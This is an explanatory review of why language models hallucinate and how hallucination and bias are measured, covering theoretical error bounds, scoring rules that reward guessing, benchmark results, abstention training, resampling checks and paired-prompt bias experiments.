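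OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit the argument. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues limit their claim of unavoidable errors to base models, because post-training can optimise for objectives other than cross-entropy. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) deliberately miscalibrated models to concentrate probability on well-learned facts, and hallucination fell.

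"Miscalibration" here means only that the model's output differs from the training text, which isn't necessarily a defect. A model that abstained exactly when its answers would be unreliable could have a large δ even if its stated confidence were accurate.

### Birthdays that appear once

Calculating the bound requires knowing how badly the model would do at checking. For arbitrary facts, meaning those that follow no pattern, one can estimate this using an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953.

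Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 800 concern well-known people who come up repeatedly, and 200 concern people who come up only once, perhaps in an obituary. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next birthday statement from the same source has a 20 per cent (200/1,000) chance of concerning somebody new. This is because if one of the 1,000 statements is removed at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the other 999 do not mention that person, and the next statement is in much the same position as the one removed.

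The errors come from questions about people whose birthdays never appeared in training. A model can memorise the 200 birthdays it saw once and answer them correctly, but it can only guess a birthday it never saw, and a guess is right one time in 365. If it always answers, its overall error rate is therefore about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9 per cent. This is why Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts if 20 per cent of them appear exactly once in training. They use the facts seen once, which they call singletons, only to estimate how much is missing from the training data.

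No cleverer algorithm can do better, because the unseen dates had no influence on training. For the purposes of the proof, somebody might as well have drawn them at random after training ended. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term allows for bad luck in the sample, and it is larger than the "20 per cent" summary suggests. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and δ = 0, a million birthday statements guarantee an error rate of only about 8 per cent. A hundred million guarantee 18 per cent. In the other direction, a simple calibrated algorithm that memorises what it has seen and picks dates at random for everyone else would make errors at most 20.1 per cent of the time with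 a hundred million statements.

The link between Good–Turing and hallucination goes back to Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They showed that some calibrated model always achieves a rate close to the estimate, so a much higher general lower bound is impossible. *Innovation* (2026) separates their conclusion that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from their conclusion that its rate roughly equals the probability of meeting an unseen fact. It also notes that one version of the bound becomes vacuous when the training corpus is large enough compared with the number of possible unseen statements.

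Kalai and Vempala's model had no prompts and no way to abstain. Adding both matters because it shows that frequent "I don't know" answers in the training text would not stop a model from stating falsehoods. A calibrated language model learns to abstain about a person as often as the text does, and that frequency does not depend on whether the model has seen the person's birthday.

The theorem covers only facts that a model has to learn by observation. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year that *The Shining* came out, 1977, which a model can't work out from a rule. Spelling and grammar follow rules, so a model can learn them from other examples. National capitals follow no rule, but they come up so often that almost none are singletons. The bound is uninformative for capitals, and models rarely get them wrong.

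The singleton rate explains errors in references to books and articles less well. Authors, publishers and other papers repeat these references, so few should be singletons, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That seems plausible, but it is a separate explanation, so the singleton rate alone cannot predict which facts a model will get wrong.

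The general bound allows for such weaknesses, because a poor model is also poor at checking whether statements are valid. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words. A trigram model therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and if the two openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much it is trained. In a more recent example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes text as tokens such as "EEP", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D.

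### Why guessing raises test scores

Post-training could teach a model to abstain about the birthdays it never saw, and developers do train for this. Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the limited success of this training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability c of being right therefore earns c points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so a model scores higher on average by guessing a birthday, even with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

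A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × L,

which is above zero only when c > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects this.) An answer that is 80 per cent likely to be right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70 per cent, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

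The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| | Abstains when unsure | Always answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 60 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real chats out of 10. Under its rubric, an unhelpful "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Giving models a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

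Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions and a simple method of reducing errors in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The method lowered the ordinary accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also improved the other three. But stating the rule was not enough by itself. With penalties of 3 or 9 and no error-reduction method, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

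The arithmetic of guessing is sound, but it describes only the best way to take a test. Whether tests cause hallucination depends on how strongly developers optimise for them. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms, which is surely true to some extent. Their experiment shows which method an accuracy score would favour, but not that developers have rejected useful methods because they scored lower on accuracy. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains appropriately when given the scoring rule may still misjudge how much an error matters in ordinary use.

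### A truth built to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat an LLM as a computable function and ignore probabilities and training objectives. A computable function is a procedure that a computer can carry out and that always finishes with an output. A second function, the "ground truth", gives the one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if its output differs from the ground truth on at least one input.

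The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models in one numbered sequence and all possible questions in another. Three of each are enough to show the idea.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
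| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

The ground truth in the bottom row reverses each answer on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on down the list. More training does not prevent these errors, because the list already includes every model at every stage of its training. If answers can be longer than "yes" or "no", one can also choose a truth for each question n that differs from the answers of models 1 to n, so that every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

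The proof first fixes a list of models and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. This shows that no model is right in every possible world, but not that every model is wrong about the facts of the real world. Xu and colleagues extend the result to the real world by arguing that their formal world is part of it. This argument is insufficient because nobody chose the facts of the real world to contradict a list of models.

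Their concrete examples are more persuasive. Listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, or about a billion for n = 30. An LLM whose running time grows more slowly than 2ⁿ must fail once n is large enough. No program can always correctly determine whether one statement follows from another in first-order logic.

These limits are real, but they apply equally to calculators and databases, so they cannot explain why LLMs hallucinate when ordinary software rarely does. They also do not explain the missing birthdays, which a program could look up. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not account for hallucinations on problems a model has the computing power to solve, and that the theorem about individual models does not apply once a model has outside sources of knowledge, such as a database or a search engine.

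### What "inevitable" means

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from the diagonal argument. It infers from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version, but they reject this reading. Even if infinitely many questions cause errors, users may almost never ask them. Suppose someone picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers lie above 20, yet the person picks one of them only about once in a million tries.

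Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough training data can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as desired, whatever the truth is and whatever users tend to ask. The proof requires every training answer to be acceptable and the training questions to come from the same distribution as users' questions. It uses a "rote memoriser", an algorithm that stores each question with its answer and returns an empty string for anything else. With enough data, the algorithm has stored nearly every question users are likely to ask.

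The amount of data required is enormous. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ different strings of 20 characters using only 26 letters and a space, while developers train on trillions of tokens. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case, so a practical model has to exploit regularities in language. They argue that when hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, and a diagonal argument cannot explain it. They do not claim that the necessary data could ever exist. Their result is compatible with the singleton theorem, which describes how much is still missing at a given amount of data.

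Kalai and colleagues offer a simpler counterexample to the claim that all systems must hallucinate. A program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, sent sums such as 3 + 8 to a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. Their own bound does not rule this out, because the program's output looks nothing like a sample of ordinary text, which makes δ large. Xu and colleagues' formal definition would count each "I don't know" as a mismatch with the ground truth, but they also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

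Hallucination is therefore inevitable only in a fairly narrow sense. A calibrated base model trained on a finite sample will state falsehoods about arbitrary facts missing from the sample, roughly as often as those facts come up. More or better data can lower that rate, and a post-trained model can avoid these errors by abstaining. The diagonal theorem guarantees errors on some inputs but does not establish how often users will encounter them.

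OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable but adds that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. Abstaining also makes a system less useful. The program with the database, for example, is perfectly reliable but nearly useless. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

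### Bias, context and over-generalisation

The theorems are much less informative about the other three failures. In Kalai and colleagues' framework, the ideal model reproduces the training distribution exactly and makes no errors. It would also reproduce every association in that distribution between names, occupations and the kind of advice people receive. The bounds concern the validity of each output separately, so they do not cover differences between outputs, such as the one between the summaries for Amina Yusuf and Emily Clark.

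Misread context is difficult for a different reason. Kalai and colleagues judge an answer from the prompt and the response alone. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition cannot identify this error because the prompt does not show which kind of phone the user meant. They suggest extending the framework with hidden context that a grader could see but the model could not. Xu and colleagues assume that each input has exactly one correct output, which rules out ambiguous prompts.

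The singleton theorem mostly doesn't apply to over-generalisation, because it covers arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to over-generalise. The general bound covers an over-broad claim in a summary if the grader counts it as an error, but nobody has a measure like the singleton rate for calculating how often such claims will occur. The bound also treats all errors alike, so a summary with one slightly broad sentence counts the same as one that invents its results. Kalai and colleagues come closest to addressing over-generalisation when they discuss prompts that differ from the training text. They suggest that some models may wrongly answer "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" because the question is rare in training text, but they offer no theorem about how often that happens.

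## Factual question tests and how often models answer wrongly

Most published hallucination rates come from tests in which a model answers factual questions and a grader checks the answers. The rates run from a few per cent to more than 90 per cent, partly because models differ, but much of the range comes from how researchers choose the questions, what they count as an error and what they divide the errors by.

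### Writing and grading the questions

In a closed-book test, the model has no documents, web access or other tools, so it can use only what it learned in training. A large current example is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the first version by having a software agent write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

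Each question had to have one short, exact answer. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several answers, so the agent narrowed it to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to a page of Python documentation, because the answer depended on one particular page. The questions also had to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer, so Jackson and colleagues tested them on models from many labs.

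The prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second LLM then compares the reply with the reference answer and gives one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of 24.8 is graded "correct", 25 "partially correct" and 28.0 "incorrect". If the model replies that it is not certain, the grade is "not attempted".

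This procedure measures whether answers are true, so an answer that repeats a mistake from the model's training text counts as incorrect. Bang and colleagues would not call that answer a hallucination.

### What to divide the errors by

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions, and no answer is partially correct.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 400 |
| Wrong | 300 | 100 |
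| Abstained | 100 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 33% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 17% |

Any of the last three rows could appear in a headline as the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis uses the bottom one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it as

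hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Model A's rate is 75 per cent, although only 33 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to know how many of the answers they receive are wrong.

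The hallucination rate can also rise as a model improves. If model A learned the answers to the 100 questions on which it abstained, it would have 700 right answers and the same 300 wrong ones, so its rate would rise from 75 to 100 per cent.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the number of right answers minus wrong answers, as a percentage of all questions. Both models have the same net score, 30. A model that always abstained would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first version of the test.

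Artificial Analysis uses another formula for its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test contributes up to 10 of the 100 points, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. Model A would earn 6 + 1.25 = 7.25 points and model B 4 + 4.17 = 8.17. Model A wins on accuracy, the two tie on net score, and model B earns more points towards the overall ranking. A developer seeking a high place in that ranking would have some reason to train for abstention, which accuracy alone does not reward.

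### Results for the newest models

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience came out in October 2026 with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had previously published and questions that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the best accuracy (79 per cent) and the best net score (67). The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answered about 12 per cent of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is much higher, at roughly 57 per cent, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among only the 21 per cent of questions it did not get right.

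Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, so it answered fewer than 4 per cent of all questions wrongly. But its accuracy can't be much above 65 per cent, or its net score would have been among the top three. Fable 5.2 is the better choice for someone who can check the answers; otherwise, Gemini 4 Carbon is better.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on that measure with 8 per cent. In mid-2026 Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with 1 per cent.

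Models have improved quickly on this test. When it launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, so it answered about half of all questions wrongly. By spring 2026, the best accuracy Artificial Analysis listed was 57 per cent, for GPT-5.5. The rise from 57 to 79 per cent probably understates the progress, because most models score lower on version 1.1 than on version 1.

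### Checking the citations

Web search makes many short factual questions easy. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with reasoning and search scored 95.1 per cent on SimpleQA, an older test in which about 3 per cent of the reference answers may be wrong. On LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1 per cent even without search. The paper therefore introduces a harder test, built from longer conversations in which the model has to cite its sources.

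HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two replies, another LLM writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

For law, medicine and research, software splits each reply into separate claims and picks five at random. For each claim, it searches the web for the cited source, opens the full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described its questions as time-sensitive, although SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

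Programming replies rarely cite anything, so the judge checks each reply as a whole for invented packages and functions, such as "read_jsonl", which does not exist in the data library pandas. A single invention makes the whole reply count as a hallucination. The averages below therefore combine the percentage of hallucinated claims in the other three subjects with the percentage of hallucinated replies in programming.

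| Hallucination rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The small GPT-5-nano had the highest rate of any model, 96.9 per cent, when answering research questions without search. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

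Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5, with most of the improvement in research and medicine. But with search, the rate rose slightly for Opus 4.5 in programming and for GPT-5.2 in law.

Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false descriptions of real ones. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent, but the share not supported by their source fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because titles appear in many places online, while a paper's details are often only in its full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results.

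These rates can include true statements, because a claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten replies, it agreed with two human annotators about the content of sources 87.9 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time. Small differences between models may therefore mean little.

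In the longer conversations, hallucination rates rose in later turns for the three subjects with citations, and between 3 and 20 per cent of the faulty references in a first reply reappeared later in the same conversation. The model's earlier replies are part of its context, so it can reuse an invented reference in its next answer. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

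In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues compared made-up artworks and papers with real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the made-up items and hallucinated more often about the obscure ones. Tests built on things that don't exist, like the Hong Kong bookstore Storyhouse, may therefore understate how often models hallucinate. Fan and colleagues think the training data usually contains some trace of an obscure item, which makes a model more likely to guess.

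### An audit of 69,557 citations

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) looked only at whether cited papers exist. Ten models produced 69,557 citations on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software compared each citation with three publication databases and scored it out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The study counted any citation scoring below 80 as a hallucination.

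By that rule, the rates ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the overall rate was 41.7 per cent. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the range to between 9.3 and 23.8 per cent and the overall rate to 17.4 per cent. The lower figures seem closer to the truth, because when Naser had another model look up 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were real. Only 6 per cent of the citations that Naser counted as hallucinations, or about 2.5 per cent of all citations, resembled no indexed publication. Most of the others were real papers with some details wrong.

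Another problem is that the rates combine two kinds of prompt. Some asked for papers from memory, but others supplied a list of candidates and told the model to choose five. Citations copied from a list are presumably real, so including them lowers the rates. This probably explains why the rates for prompts that asked for recent papers (74.1 per cent) and classic ones (55.0 per cent) are both far above the overall rate. It may also make GPT-5-mini's rate misleadingly low. That model produced far fewer citations than most of the others, and if it gave fewer mainly when it had to rely on memory, a larger share of its total came from the lists.

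Naser claims that citation hallucination is "induced, not intrinsic", based on 3,030 control responses that contained no citations. However, the control prompts included an explicit instruction not to cite any papers, so the result shows only that the models followed it. It doesn't show what they would do if a user asked for an explanation without mentioning references.

Agreement between models was a good sign that a paper existed. Of the titles that only one model cited, 16.5 per cent matched a real publication, compared with 87.4 per cent of titles cited by two models and 95.6 per cent of those cited by three or more. This makes sense because models can learn the same real titles from their training data but are unlikely to invent the same false one. However, if Naser's comparison included the supplied lists, some of the agreement arose because models were choosing from the same list.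 Agreement also only helps to establish that a paper exists, and HalluHard's results suggest that inaccurate descriptions of papers are the larger problem.

The audit left out the largest models, so it can't show how often they invent references. It also doesn't cover false references in published papers, where authors and reviewers have had a chance to remove them.

### From test scores to everyday use

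None of these tests measures how often people meet hallucinations in ordinary use. That depends on what people ask as well as on the model. Suppose a model answers 12 per cent of expert-level questions wrongly, as Fable 5.2 did, and 1 per cent of all other questions, a figure invented for this example. If 2 per cent of a person's questions are at expert level, the overall error rate is

0.02 × 12% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.2%.

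If 30 per cent are, it is 4.3 per cent. A lawyer and a teenager could have very different experiences of the same model.

Test designers choose difficult questions, because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank them. AA-Omniscience covers fields that account for 44 per cent of US wages, so its subjects resemble real work, but Artificial Analysis removes questions once they become too easy for models. The error rate therefore depends partly on when the company last updated the test. Many people also use products that search the web, which isn't possible in a closed-book test, and they ask for advice, drafts and summaries that have no single right answer.

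Directly estimating how often models answer wrongly in everyday use would mean checking every factual claim in a random sample of real conversations. Privacy makes such samples hard to obtain, and the checking is slow. The two annotators for HalluHard needed about ten hours for some 120 claims. Even a reliable count would not show how many of the errors people believed or acted on.

### Rewarding abstention in training

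If ordinary grading rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, an obvious remedy is to reward "I don't know" during training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, using two small models and multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. During reinforcement learning, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer −1. Every abstention received the same reward, r, whose value they varied.

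By the same arithmetic as for penalties in tests, an answer with probability c of being right is better than abstaining only when

c > (1 + r)/2.

With r = 0.3, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 65 per cent likely to be right. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained |
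|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The top row is what the formula predicts. Each question had four possible answers, so a random guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right, while abstaining gains nothing.

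Before training, and with no option to abstain, Qwen answered 67.5 per cent of the questions correctly and 32.5 per cent wrongly. The highest reward cut its wrong answers by about two-thirds, but also reduced the share of questions it answered correctly by 19.5 percentage points. The model was more likely to abstain on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. It answered 82 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, whereas abstaining at random would have left that figure at 67.5 per cent.

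Granite initially answered less than half the questions correctly. Always answering would have earned it slightly less than zero on average, so always abstaining was better whenever the reward for abstaining was zero or more. With a reward of 0.3, it abstained on every question, which shows that a reward that suits one model can make another stop answering.

On mathematics problems without multiple-choice options, Granite hardly ever abstained before training, so the reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30 per cent of the answers with "I don't know". Wrong answers then fell from 50 to 26 per cent and right answers from 50 to 35 per cent.

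The medical test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Both models are also very small by current standards. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4 per cent on AA-Omniscience is better evidence that a large model can learn to abstain without becoming useless.

### Asking again and comparing the answers

Another remedy leaves the model as it is and asks the same question several times. If the model is inventing an answer, it will often invent a different one each time. Simply comparing the wording would produce false alarms, because "3 May" and "the third of May" are the same birthday. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues, who called such arbitrary errors confabulations, published a method known as semantic entropy that compares meanings instead. An LLM puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If a fraction pₖ of the answers falls in group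 k, the entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

Suppose a model gives a person's birthday ten times. If all ten answers mean 3 May, H is 0, even if the wording varies. If seven mean 3 May and three mean 9 June, H is 0.61. If all ten dates differ, H is 2.30, and the software can warn the user or withhold the answer. This method requires generating ten answers instead of one and comparing up to 45 pairs of them.

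The citation audit offers some newer evidence for the principle. Titles that a model cited in only one of three runs matched a real publication 28.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for titles that appeared in two or more runs. The supplied lists may have inflated this result too.

Resampling can't detect an error that the model repeats, as GPT-3.5 Turbo often did on college mathematics. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, found the same weakness in a method that combines three checks. It measures how well three answers to the same question agree (A), how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded (P), and how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text (C). The software blocks the answer if

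1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55.

Hintsanen tested this on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models. Ten came with two contradictory sources, and the correct response was to abstain. With the check in place, GPT-4o still answered seven of the ten. It picked one source and kept to it, so its answers were consistent and used words from the supplied text.

An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked better on those questions. GPT-4o then abstained on all ten, though it also refused to answer one of the ten questions it could have answered from the text. Combining the instruction with the check reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's hallucinations from 6 to 4 per cent of the 50 questions. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the combination gave the same overall results as the instruction alone, but required several extra answers per question.

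## Paired-prompt experiments on bias learned from training data

Researchers test for bias by comparing a model's answers to prompts that differ only in a name, a dialect or a demographic label, as with the summaries for Amina Yusuf and Emily Clark. Some of these experiments found that models favour white or male job candidates, and others found the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the type and age of the models tested, and some of the rest comes from differences in the task.

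### How a word association becomes a decision

Pretraining rewards a model for learning which words go together. Suppose that in the training text, the pronoun following a mention of a nurse is "she" 90 per cent of the time. A model that predicts this text well will give "she" a probability of about 0.9 after a similar opening. At temperature zero it will write "she" every time, so its output will be more skewed than the text it learned from.

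Names acquire associations in the same way. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier programs that represented a word's meaning by the words that appear near it. Several of these programs, trained on ordinary text, reproduced associations that psychologists had found in people with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly someone pairs words, such as women's names with "home". The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that such associations can affect an LLM's decisions as well as its choice of words.

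When a model screens a résumé, the candidate's name is part of the text that determines the probabilities of "yes" and "no". At temperature zero, if the name shifts these probabilities only slightly, the decision changes only if they were nearly equal, so bias in yes-or-no decisions should appear mostly among borderline candidates.

Post-training can weaken an association. *Bias of AI-generated content* compared news articles by GPT-3 with articles by ChatGPT, a model of the same size that OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. It measured how far the share of male or female words in each model's articles differed from the share in matching articles from *The New York Times* or Reuters. The average difference was 16.9 percentage points for GPT-3 and 15.4 for ChatGPT, a small improvement with overlapping margins of error.

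Human raters can only mark down the associations they notice, so others remain in the model. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* that data filtering and human feedback remove much of the open racism found on the web. Neither step targets text that mocks a dialect without mentioning race.

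Post-training could also overcorrect for bias. If raters penalise answers that disfavour a minority more heavily than answers that favour it, a model scores best by slightly favouring the minority. This is a plausible cause of hiring results that favour Black and female candidates, but a proper test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

### Changing one detail

Economists used paired applications to study employers long before LLMs existed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises two well-known experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) reported that fictitious applicants in Boston and Chicago received 50 per cent more callbacks if they had white-sounding names than if they had Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points from about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. An LLM can judge two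 identical résumés in separate conversations, whereas an employer who receives both might notice that they are the same.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 résumés twice, once with each kind of name.

| | Black-sounding name selected | Black-sounding name rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name selected | 400 | 60 |
| White-sounding name rejected | 40 | 500 |

The selection rate is 46 per cent for white-sounding names (460/1,000) and 44 per cent for Black-sounding names (440/1,000), a gap of 2 points. Only the 100 pairs with split decisions contribute to the gap. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, checks whether a split as uneven as 60 to 40 could easily arise by chance:

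(|60 − 40| − 1)² / (60 + 40) = 3.61.

The result must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so 1,000 pairs are not quite enough to establish this gap. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, the result would be 39.6.

The name appears to have changed 10 per cent of the decisions, although the gap is only 2 points. Some of those changes may come from run-to-run variation, which persists even at temperature zero. A researcher would also have to run each résumé twice under the same name to find out how many.

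Names can suggest a person's class or age as well as their race, and some are much more common in training text than others. Researchers usually address this by using many names for each group, so that the result does not depend on any single name.

### Dialect and résumé ranking in 2024

Hofmann and colleagues varied dialect instead of names. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standardised American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They placed each version in a sentence such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and compared the probabilities that models assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". The results were similar for a second set of tweets, in which the texts in the two dialects did not match in meaning.

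The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In one experiment, the only evidence in a criminal trial was a tweet by the defendant. The models chose conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standardised English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases with African American English and 22.8 per cent with standardised English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

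Training against open racism had little effect on prejudice triggered by dialect. Hofmann and colleagues scored the adjectives that models associated most strongly with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt mentioned African Americans directly, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. When the prompt indicated race only through dialect, the average was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

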